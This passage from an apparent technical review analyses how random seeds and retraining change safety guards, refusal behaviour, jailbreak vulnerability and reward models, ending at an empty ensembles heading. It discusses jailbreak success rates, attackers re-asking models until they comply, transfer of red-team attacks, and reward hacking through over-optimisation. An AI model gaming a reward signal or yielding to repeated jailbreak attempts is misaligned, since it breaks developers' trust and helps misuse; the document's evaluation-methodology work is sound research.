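The seed also affects how unevenly errors fall across subjects. Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, fine-tuned 14 language models, with 12 million to 400 million weights, on Jigsaw and HateXplain. The seed set the last layers' starting weights and the sampling of training batches. For each fine-tuned copy, they measured how much the miss rate and the false alarm rate differed between texts that mention a subject such as religion and texts that don't. They reported the larger difference, a measure known as equalized odds.

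For DeBERTa-large, the biggest model, balanced accuracy on HateXplain stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, but the fairness gap for religion ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, the model could be among the best or the worst in the study on accuracy and fairness together. On Jigsaw, the fairness gap varied by up to 0.05. Model size explained little of the variation on either dataset.

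Rates for a subgroup vary more between runs than the overall average does, partly because they come from fewer texts. Suppose a test has 2,000 texts, of which 100 are harmless and mention religion, and any two runs disagree on 10% of texts of every kind. Among equally good runs, the standard deviation would be 0.5 points for overall accuracy and 2.2 points for the false alarm rate on those 100 texts. If there were only 20 such texts, the standard deviation of their false alarm rate would be 5 points.

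As with the guard models of Alderete and colleagues, opposite errors can cancel in balanced accuracy, so a run that readily flags any mention of religion may have an ordinary score but a large gap. The gap measure adds to the effect because it takes the larger of two absolute differences, so noise can only make a classifier that treats both groups alike look worse.

The HateXplain result probably partly reflects real differences between runs. If the study used about 11 seeds, as it did in its experiment on the amount of training data, a range of 0.19 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.06. Test noise alone could produce a standard deviation that large only if the rate was measured on fewer than about 70 texts.

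One would also expect real differences from a small training set, because it contains few examples on any one subject and so leaves more of the classifier's behaviour on that subject to chance. Baldini and colleagues suggest that training on HateXplain was less stable because the dataset is much smaller than Jigsaw. On Jigsaw, adding training data generally kept narrowing the gap after accuracy had stopped improving.

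The same reasoning applies to a guard model's miss rate on a single category of harm, such as weapons. If a developer picks a copy by its average score, its miss rate on each category will depend largely on chance.

### Guards built on language models

Many newer guards are language models fine-tuned to give a verdict, sometimes after writing out their reasoning. They often have billions of weights. Papers about them usually report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful texts that the guard flags). F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high.

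Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, measured how much a reasoning guard depends on its training examples. They drew four random subsets of their training data at each of four sizes and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on each.

| Training examples | Average F1 | Standard deviation, overall | Prompts only | Responses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **500** | 0.746 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
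| **1,000** | 0.780 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| **2,500** | 0.828 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| **5,000** | 0.840 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The overall standard deviation fell from 0.016 at 500 examples to 0.005 at 5,000. The paper describes this as a consistent reduction, but all of that drop came between 500 and 1,000 examples. The improvement is clear for prompts and slight for responses. Four runs are too few for a precise estimate. At 5,000 examples, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.019.

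Sreedhar and colleagues also ran each trained guard four times, and F1 on the main safety tests varied by only 0.002 to 0.004. They cite this variation beside their main results, but it comes from sampling and doesn't measure variation from retraining. Further training on difficult examples improved F1 by about 0.005. If each trained guard's F1 varies by 0.005, the difference between two guards varies by 0.007, so a gain of that size could easily be due to chance. The benefit of reasoning is more credible, since it was 0.009 for the main model and 0.023 when they repeated the experiment with a smaller model from another family.

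Three papers each present a guard model and report its results for three training seeds. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents ARBITER, which generates arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe before classifying it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-GUARD, a faster version that does not write out the arguments. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small guard for Russian and English.

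| Guard | Weights | Standard deviation of F1, familiar kinds of text | Unfamiliar kinds of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARBITER** | 8 billion | 0.20 to 0.39 points | 0.10 to 1.08 points |
| **LR-GUARD** | 8 billion | 0.19 to 0.55 points | 0.15 to 1.05 points |
| **HiveTraceGuard-Pro** | 0.6 billion | 0.4 to 1.1 points | 1.0 points |

The ARBITER and LR-GUARD papers both present these figures as evidence of stability. Each figure alone is weak evidence, because with three runs the true standard deviation could be six times the estimate. Together they are more convincing. LR-GUARD has three versions, each trained on a different dataset. Assuming the versions are equally variable, their pooled standard deviation is 0.41 points on familiar prompts (95% interval 0.27 to 0.91) and 0.62 points on unfamiliar ones.

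F1 can stay fairly steady while the two error rates change a lot. Two versions of LR-GUARD had F1 scores of 82.4 and 79.0 on the same Aegis 2.0 prompts, but one missed 6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 40% of harmless ones, while the other missed 28% and wrongly flagged 12%. These versions differ in their training data, but *TRACE* showed that a new seed can have a similar effect. Across three runs of one test, the false alarm rate averaged 6.1% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, while F1 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The three runs shared one trained component, so these figures leave out some variation. The LR-GUARD paper gives miss rates and false alarm rates for only one of its three seeds, so a developer can't tell how much they would change with a new seed.

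Copies of a guard can have similar accuracy and still disagree on individual prompts. By the formula above, a standard deviation of 0.5 points in accuracy on 1,700 prompts is compatible with a pairwise disagreement of up to 8.5%, about the same as for the toxicity classifiers. Retraining a guard could therefore change its decision on as many as one prompt in twelve, even if its average scores look very stable.

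### Rankings with one score per guard

Even researchers who train several copies of their own guard usually compare it with a single score for each rival. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER beat every other guard on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts and responses, and on ToxicChat. The margins over the nearest rivals were 0.08 and 0.09 points. The standard error of ARBITER's average over three runs is at least 0.12 points, which is larger than either margin, so these results are ties.

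*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. The paper averages results over three seeds and calls improvements of at least 0.5 F1 points statistically significant. Its significance test repeatedly resamples the evaluation prompts, which accounts for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. A significant result therefore applies only to the trained copies that were tested.

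Other papers print one score per model with no spread. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 for its guard, within 1.7 points of the best rival. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports 90.9 for a guard with 0.8 billion weights and 92.1 for one with 4 billion, and attributes the improvement to size. A score without a spread may come from one run or from an average of several, so readers should treat it as a single run unless the paper says otherwise. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, as LR-GUARD's did on unfamiliar prompts, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. HaloGuard's gain of 1.2 points would then be suggestive at most, although averages over several benchmarks probably vary less.

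Scores for single categories of harm should be read with even more caution. The LR-GUARD paper compares its guard with ARBITER on 14 categories, using one seed. LR-GUARD scored higher in three and lower in two, with gaps of 1.1 to 2.4 points, some of which reflect a difference of only one prompt.

In the largest recent comparison, Oblakov and colleagues tested 35 released guards once each, including versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma. The scores don't show how many copies of each guard the developers trained, or how they chose which one to release. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third with an overall score of 0.7432, just ahead of a guard with 0.7420. Oblakov and colleagues warn against relying on this order, because the gap is far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.011 between their own three runs on one of the tests. That is a good reason not to call one recipe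 better than the other. For someone choosing which of the two guards to download, the more relevant question is whether the gap of 0.0012 would hold on a different set of test prompts.

Oblakov and colleagues also make it unusually clear that they released the copy from the first run of the recipe. They trained the other two later to measure the variation, so they did not pick the best of three. The released copy still scored a little above average, with an F1 of 0.852 on disguised Russian prompts against a mean of 0.844.

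A team that downloads a guard model's released weights can get different decisions from the published ones. Oblakov and colleagues ran the same checkpoint on the same prompts through two testing systems. One produced 475 false alarms and 354 misses, and the other produced 500 false alarms and 339 misses. Before relying on a guard's published error rates, a team should therefore test the checkpoint in the software that will run it.

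## How much refusing models vary

A refusing model's behaviour can vary between attempts and between training runs. Researchers have measured this variation by sampling replies from one finished model, by repeating its fine-tuning and by repeating its pretraining.

### Asking the same model again

*The Instability of Safety* tested four language models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreaks added. Each model responded to every request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At 0 the model always takes the most likely word, and at 1 it draws words according to its probabilities. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help.

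On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

| Share of requests whose label changed | Temperature 0 (5 replies) | Temperature 1 (5 replies) | All temperatures (20 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| **Qwen 3 8B** | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

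The last column is higher partly because it covers more replies, just as the share of texts with any disagreement grew with the number of toxicity classifiers. The chance that two replies to the same request get different labels is much lower, between about 6% and 11%, given that on average 94.6% of a request's labels matched its most common label.

These changes largely cancel out over a whole test. If replies to different requests vary independently, Jordan's formula gives a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points for the overall rate of harmful answers when each model answers the 876 requests once. One pass is therefore enough for a fairly stable average, but it is less reliable for individual requests. For Llama, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures slightly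 overstate reliability because the majority includes the reply being checked.

The average can also mislead a developer worried about persistent misuse, because an attacker can ask again. If a model answers a request 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one answer 65% of the time. Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced full help at least once in 20 replies. For half of those, an attacker would need two attempts or fewer on average. Anyone reporting a refusing model's miss rate should therefore state how many attempts it covers.

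Some changes of label are only to or from partial help. The share of requests with a changed label falls from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal, and to 17.8% if it counts as a harmful answer. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, compared with about 20% of requests about hacking or misinformation. The overall figure may therefore be a poor guide to stability on the subjects that a developer considers most dangerous.

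Some of the changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, and Claude still gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets. Judge error alone therefore explains at least 9 of the 81 requests whose labels changed at that temperature. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Claude on 89.1% of the replies from two of the models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Keeping only the replies on which both judges agreed reduced the share of requests with a changed label from 26.8% to 17.5%. That drop mixes judge error with real variation, because the judges tend to disagree about borderline replies, which are also where a model's behaviour varies.

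### Repeating the fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied models that lose some of their safety training when a user fine-tunes them on harmless data (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers. They trained five copies in each setting, each with a different seed, and saved every copy after each of five epochs. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfils.

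The widest range was among Llama copies trained for four epochs, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. At rates this high, test noise on 440 requests has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so the scores of five equally harmful copies would span less than 5 points on average. The 9-point range therefore probably reflects some real difference between the copies. But it overstates the usual spread because it is the largest of 40 ranges, one for each combination of model, dataset, epoch and temperature. It also seems to come from the tests at a temperature of 0.7, where random sampling adds to the variation from training.

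Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made both open models substantially more harmful in every setting, so their main conclusion does not depend on the seed. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. Llama copies were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one copy could have concluded the opposite.

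Those experiments show how reliably harmless data erodes refusal, but not how reliably safety training creates it. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to refuse requests for political persuasion while still answering factual questions about politics. They repeated three training recipes with a second seed and compared the two copies after each of up to 12 epochs, which gave 35 comparisons on each measure. The table shows the largest gap on each measure. Its last column gives the highest standard deviation that test noise could cause in the gap between two equally good copies.

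| Measure | Prompts | Largest gap between seeds | Test noise in the gap, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of political persuasion | 6,000 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Refusals of harmful prompts near the boundary | 1,539 | 3.1 points | 1.8 points |
| False alarms on harmless prompts near the boundary | 1,539 | 6.5 points | 1.8 points |
| Harmful responses on three general tests | 2,915 | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
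| False alarms on XSTest (harmless but harmful-looking) | 250 | 8.0 points | 4.5 points |

The largest gap, 8.0 points on XSTest, is weak evidence of a real difference. It amounts to 20 prompts, is less than two standard deviations of the noise the test could produce, and is the most extreme of 35 comparisons. The 4.1-point gap in refusing political persuasion is more than four standard deviations, so those two copies almost certainly differed. López-Ávila and colleagues warn that two seeds can't give a robust estimate of variance. By the standard formula, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.45 to 32 times an estimate from two runs.

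Even a rough estimate of seed variation helps in judging the other results, most of which come from one seed. Adding harmless political prompts to the training data reduced false alarms near the boundary from 32.9% to 4.2%, a far larger change than any gap between seeds. Replacing borrowed answers in the training data with the model's own answers reduced false alarms on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%. That 10-point drop is only slightly larger than the biggest gap between seeds, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it is more credible because the same replacement in another version of the recipe reduced false alarms from 25.2% to 4.4%.

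In another small experiment on safety training, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* starts from one fine-tuned copy of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and repeats the next training stage with three seeds that change only the order of the examples. This stage teaches the model to prefer the better of two replies. The three resulting copies refused 55.6%, 49.9% and 50.9% of one set of jailbreak prompts, and 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The first copy refused the most on all seven sets of prompts, so its seed seems to have made it more cautious in general, much as a lower threshold does for a guard model. Repeating the training with the same seed changed no refusal rate by more than 1.6 percentage points.

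### Repeating the pretraining

The main experiment in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* tests whether a new pretraining run on the same data would leave a model with the same weaknesses. It uses the 150 models described in the section on meta-analysis, which come from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and two rounds of safety training per run. The base models have 1 billion weights and come from DataDecide, a public collection. The pretraining seed set the starting weights and the data order, while the safety-training seed set only the order of the examples. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

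For each prompt, the researchers calculated the share of a model's replies that were not refusals, then correlated these shares between pairs of models. A high correlation means that both models tend to fail to refuse the same prompts. They can still fail at different rates, since the correlation would be 1 even if one model failed 10 percentage points more often on every prompt.

Sampling noise makes this correlation too low. Each share comes from only 20 replies, so even two identical models would not match exactly. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

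corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of model A × reliability of model B)

A model's reliability is the expected correlation between two separate sets of 20 replies from it. To estimate it, the researchers split the 20 replies into odd- and even-numbered halves and correlated the two sets of shares. Ten replies give noisier shares than 20, so the researchers adjusted the correlation between halves, r, to 2r/(1 + r). For example, if r is 0.896, the reliability is 0.945. If two models both have that reliability, an observed correlation of 0.930 between them becomes 0.930/0.945, or 0.984.

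The correction seems to work well. The researchers repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same seeds, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The original and repeated models had an average corrected correlation of 0.9999.

The next table compares pairs of models that share a pretraining run, pairs that share only the pretraining data, and pairs that share neither. All the models had the same safety training apart from the order of the examples.

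| | Same pretraining run | New run, same data | New run, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Correlation after removing shared difficulty | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of one model's most effective tenth of prompts on the other, relative to the first | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

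A new pretraining run reduced the correlation by 0.173, and also changing the dataset reduced it by another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on the pretraining run than on the data, at least among these datasets.

Much of the 0.811 correlation exists because some prompts are harder than others for every model. The second row removes this effect for the prompts that combine a harmful request with a reusable attack template. The researchers estimated how strong each template was and how readily each model answered each request, then subtracted both. The remainder reflects each model's particular weakness to specific combinations of template and request, and it correlated much less between two pretraining runs on the same data.

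A jailbreak counts as reliable in the third row if it gets past the model at least 90% of the time. Even models from the same pretraining run agree on only 75% of these, partly because a success rate measured from 20 replies can easily fall just above 90% on one model and just below it on the other. Complete reversals are rare. Only 0.2% of prompts succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% of the time on another model from a new run on the same data.

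The large role of pretraining fits Yang and Park's result that pretraining runs differed most on unfamiliar questions. But the seed alone does not determine a model's weaknesses. The researchers repeated one model's pretraining twice with the same seed and checked that the starting weights were identical. After safety training, the original and the two reruns had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one run.

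In a shorter test, runs with the same seed had slightly different weights after one training step because the GPU arithmetic was not deterministic. After full pretraining, the weights of a rerun with the same seed were 94% as far from the original weights as those of a run with a different seed. To keep a model's known strengths and weaknesses, a developer therefore has to save the base model's weights, because the seed is not enough to reproduce them unless training is fully deterministic.

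### Average rates and comparisons between datasets

The dataset matters more for how often a model fails. It accounted for about half of the variance in average failure rates, and the pretraining run for about a third, as described in the section on meta-analysis. This is consistent with the correlations, which don't depend on a model's overall failure rate. A dataset can make a model easier to break in general without much affecting which prompts work best.

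The standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs on one dataset, and 2.1 between safety-training seeds on one base model. Sampling added only 0.15 points because each model gave more than 60,000 replies. An estimate of a dataset's average from one model therefore has a standard error of 3.4 points, about as large as the standard deviation between datasets.

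This makes comparisons based on one model per dataset unreliable. Across all such comparisons, the single models put the datasets in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models for each dataset. Even when the averages differed by at least 2 points, the order was wrong 14.8% of the time. The true error rates are probably slightly higher, since the averages include the models being compared.

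Repeating only the safety training takes less compute than also repeating pretraining, but it reduces the standard error less. Four safety-training seeds on one base model give a standard error of 2.9 points, while two base models with one seed each give 2.4. Three base models lower it to 2.0, and reaching 1 point would take about 12. Pretraining one of these small models took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for its safety training, so a developer may have to repeat only the safety training and accept a less precise estimate.

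The pretraining run seems to matter even more for false alarms. On harmless prompts, it accounted for 72% of the variance in refusal rates, and the dataset accounted for 12%. Developers who compare pretraining data by how often the models refuse harmless requests therefore have even more reason to use several base models.

### How far to trust the judge

WildGuard, a guard model that can also recognise refusals, labelled the replies in these pretraining experiments. By its labels, the 150 models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 replies by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had correctly labelled 97.7% of the replies the researchers considered real answers, but only 52.8% of the replies it labelled as answers were real answers. (The two 52.8% figures match by coincidence.) Correcting for these errors lowered the average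 failure rate to 27.8%, with an interval from 23.0% to 32.4%.

A 25-point error is much larger than the variation between training runs. If a developer must show that a miss rate is below a fixed limit, checking the judge against human labels could matter more than training another copy.

The correlations are less sensitive to this problem, because they don't change when all of a model's rates are multiplied by the same number. But two models from one pretraining run often give similar replies, so the judge might make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. To check this, the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. Without the correction for sampling noise, models from the same run correlated at 0.635 and models from different runs at 0.479, a difference of 0.156 with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. The judge's labels on the same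 replies gave a difference of 0.203. Judge error therefore doesn't fully explain the effect of the pretraining run, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The breakdown of variance in average rates depends more on the judge. When another guard model, Qwen3Guard, was the judge, the dataset's share fell from about half to 23%, and the pretraining run's share rose to 49%. The claim that data matters most for average rates is therefore tentative. With either judge, the pretraining run has a large effect on which prompts succeed.

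### Carrying red-team results over to a new model

When a developer red-teams one model (attacks it on purpose to find its weaknesses) and then pretrains another on the same data, the old jailbreaks are still worth testing. One model's most effective tenth of prompts worked 93% as well on a model from a new run. But resisting the old jailbreaks would not show that the new model is safe, because about 39% of the new model's reliable jailbreaks would not have been reliable on the old one. The figure is 25% for two models from the same pretraining run, so the new run does not account for all of the 39%.

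Rankings of attacks carry over less well. Of 91 attack templates, the same one was most successful on both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a new pretraining run reversed the order 25% of the time, compared with 2% for a new safety-training seed. A red team with little time should therefore test more than the attacks that worked best on the previous model.

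New safety data is also a reason to make a new list of the model's weaknesses, even if the base model stays the same. The researchers replaced the safety examples in the training data with a similar number from other public collections and retrained three base models. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs with the same safety data. When both changed, the correlation was 0.470. If only the order of the safety examples changes, the old list of weaknesses is still a good guide, but the developer should measure the average failure rate again.

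These figures come from models much smaller than most deployed ones, all from one family and with similar safety training. The effect of a new pretraining run was no smaller in models with 150 million or 300 million weights. Another group pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights for a different purpose, which took about 15,000 GPU-hours per model. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a large model. Until then, the cautious course is to red-team each newly pretrained model separately, even if its data and safety training have not changed.

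## How much reward models vary, and what ensembles of them achieve

Developers often use a reward model's scores to train language models to refuse harmful requests. Retraining the reward model with a new seed can therefore change the behaviour of every language model trained on its scores. Most published measurements concern summaries and helpful answers, so they show how this happens better than they show how large the effect is for safety.

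### What a reward score means

The usual training data for a reward model are pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or an AI has marked the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns the rewards r of two responses, y₁ and y₂, into a probability:

probability that y₁ is better = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the marked preferences as probable as possible:

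objective = average of log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Scores of 3 and 1 give the first response an 88% chance of being better. Scores of 13 and 11 give the same 88%. In general, adding a constant C(x) to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because it cancels:

[r(x, y₁) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + C(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Training therefore does not fix the constant, so it can differ between prompts and between runs. If a response scores 3 in one run and 13 in another, its scores relative to other responses may still be identical in both runs. A fair comparison between runs uses the difference between two responses' scores, the ranking of several responses, or pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labeled pairs in which the better response scores higher. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as toxic or not toxic, have no free constant.

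### Ten heads on one base model

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) compared ten reward models built on Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google. The models scored responses from RewardBench, a public test made of response pairs, and the variance of the ten scores for each response ranged from about 3 to 14. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by the same researchers, also measured the variance of the difference between the scores of the two responses in a pair. Both columns below are averages over the pairs in a category.

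| RewardBench category | Variance of the better response's score | Variance of the difference within a pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| **Hard chat** | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| **Safety** | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| **Reasoning** | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the errors on the two responses were independent, the variance of the difference would be about twice that of a single score, or about 11 for the safety pairs. The measured value was 1.56, so most of the raw variance on safety is a shift that both responses share, which does not affect which one scores higher.

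Two models can rank the same response higher by different margins, such as 2 points and 4 points, so the remaining variance is not quite the evidence of disagreement about preferences that Banerjee and colleagues take it to be. To learn how often retraining would change the choice, a developer would need to count the pairs whose order changes.

These ten models also shared the same base and differed only in their heads, the final layers that turn the 2,048 numbers the base computes for a response into one score. The researchers first trained one complete reward model, then froze its base, added nine more heads, and trained only the heads. Because all ten heads receive the same numbers, their scores can't show how the base would have differed after another run.

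Freezing the base could understate the variation, but training the heads so briefly could overstate it. With the published settings, each weight in a head could move by only about 0.01 in total, and software usually starts such weights at random values at least that large. Much of the variance may therefore come from the starting weights. The ten heads were also trained unequally, since one had already gone through the first stage.

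The very low figure for reasoning has a similar explanation. A head computes a weighted sum, so if the base produces nearly the same numbers for two responses, any head will score them nearly the same. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that these numbers differ least for RewardBench's reasoning pairs, often because the two responses differ only in one small mistake. The heads' agreement on reasoning may only mean that none of them separates the two responses by much.

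### Five seeds on RewardBench

Xie and colleagues measure the effect of full retraining better, because they updated all the weights in every run. They noticed that Bradley–Terry training makes only small corrections for pairs that are close together, even when the model ranks them wrongly. Their method, NormBT, gives such pairs more weight. They trained five copies of the reward model with the standard Bradley–Terry objective and five with NormBT.

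| Category | Standard accuracy | NormBT accuracy | Gain, with its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat** | 94.69% | 95.03% | 0.34 ± 0.19 |
| **Hard chat** | 37.48% | 38.00% | 0.52 ± 0.40 |
| **Safety** | 75.11% | 74.95% | −0.16 ± 0.49 |
| **Reasoning** | 65.34% | 70.50% | 5.16 ± 2.13 |

If the errors are standard errors of the difference, the 95% interval for the safety gain runs from −1.3 to 1.0 points, so the method may make safety slightly better or slightly worse. Even the reasoning gain, at 2.4 standard errors, is only just above the 2.3 needed for significance with ten runs.

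The same errors imply a standard deviation between runs of about 0.8 points on safety and 3.4 on reasoning. RewardBench has 740 safety pairs, on which test noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.8 points, so the safety results show no sign that the runs differed in average accuracy. On the roughly 1,400 reasoning pairs, independent test noise could produce at most about 1.4 points, so the runs probably did differ in accuracy on reasoning.

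In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues trained one reward model per method for each of four combinations of base model and training data. NormBT raised the safety score by 2.5 points in one combination and lowered it by 1.1 in another. Someone who saw only the best result might have concluded that NormBT makes reward models safer.

Xie and colleagues tested one pair of models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Accuracy on safety rose from 49.6% to 54.0%, a gain of 20 prompts out of 450. The gap between two equally good runs could have a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points, so this result alone can't establish an improvement.

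### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the most thorough seed experiment on reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The pretraining seed set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each base model five times for each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per size and task. Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and the other between an assistant's replies. The third used labels for whether a summary was faithful to its source.

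On held-out data of the familiar kind, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 points. Differences appeared when the researchers used the models for best-of-n selection. One reward model chose the best of several summaries, and other reward models then scored its choice. These are the average scores for the largest models:

| Summaries to choose from | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by a model with another fine-tuning seed | Scored by a model with another pretraining seed |
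|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model chose among 64 summaries, its own scores suggested a gain of 2.21. The gain was 11% smaller when measured with models from the same pretraining run and 24% smaller when measured with models from other runs. The choosing model was partly rewarding its own error, some of which is shared by models from the same pretraining run. Using larger models did not eliminate the gap in measured gain.

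The reward models also chose different summaries. Given 16 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they did not. With 64 summaries, they agreed 43% and 26% of the time. Some of this decline is unavoidable because a larger set contains more summaries of nearly equal quality, but that doesn't explain why models with different pretraining seeds agree less often.

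Eisenstein and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model's weights so that its responses score higher. As training went on, the reward models' rankings of the language model's summaries diverged. The rankings diverged more when the reward models came from different pretraining runs, and when the language model was freer to move away from its starting point. The language model had become specialised to the reward model it was trained on.

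Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can produce language models with different flaws, so a developer who approves a reward model by its accuracy still knows little about the language model that training will produce.

### How over-optimisation happens

Over-optimisation occurs when responses' reward-model scores keep rising while their true quality falls. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) treats it as a measurable case of reward hacking, a broader term for behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer would not endorse.

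The mechanism is easiest to see in best-of-n selection, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses. Each score combines the response's quality with some error, so the selected response tends to be both good and overrated. When n is small, quality usually determines which response is selected. A larger n brings in rarer responses, some unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and errors in scoring these can be large enough to outweigh any difference in quality.

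Suppose the quality of responses follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model ranks them perfectly, except that one response in 1,000 is bad, with a quality of −2, but gets a higher score than any normal response.

| Responses, n | Chance that the set includes an overrated response | Average quality of the returned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
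| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −2.0 |

The average score rises through the last row of the table, while quality peaks a little below 100 responses and then falls sharply. The fault would barely affect the result of an ordinary accuracy test, because 1,000 test pairs would include only about two of the overrated responses.

Reinforcement learning can make the same kind of response more common. Developers usually limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's output has moved from that of its starting version. Best-of-n selection produces a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 responses and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning often produces a much larger divergence, so reward errors can do more harm.

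### Three ways to combine reward models

An ensemble can help if its members make different errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance of R₁, …, R_k

The developer chooses λ, which sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. In the hypothetical example below, response A is the best of three. One of five reward models badly overrates B, and all five overrate C.

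| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| **B** | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| **C** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.2 | 4 | 4.1 |

The mean ranks B above A because one large error outweighs four sensible scores. The minimum and the penalised mean rank A above B. All three rules select C, because an error that every member makes can't be detected from the scores.

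If one member's free constant for a prompt happened to be 10 points lower than the others', that member would supply the minimum for almost every response, and the other four would have almost no influence. Differences between members' constants also distort the variance, because they mix with real disagreement. They don't affect the ranking by the mean, since they add the same amount to every response. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this in training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pushes the two scores towards opposite sides of zero and so fixes the constant.

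### What the ensembles achieved

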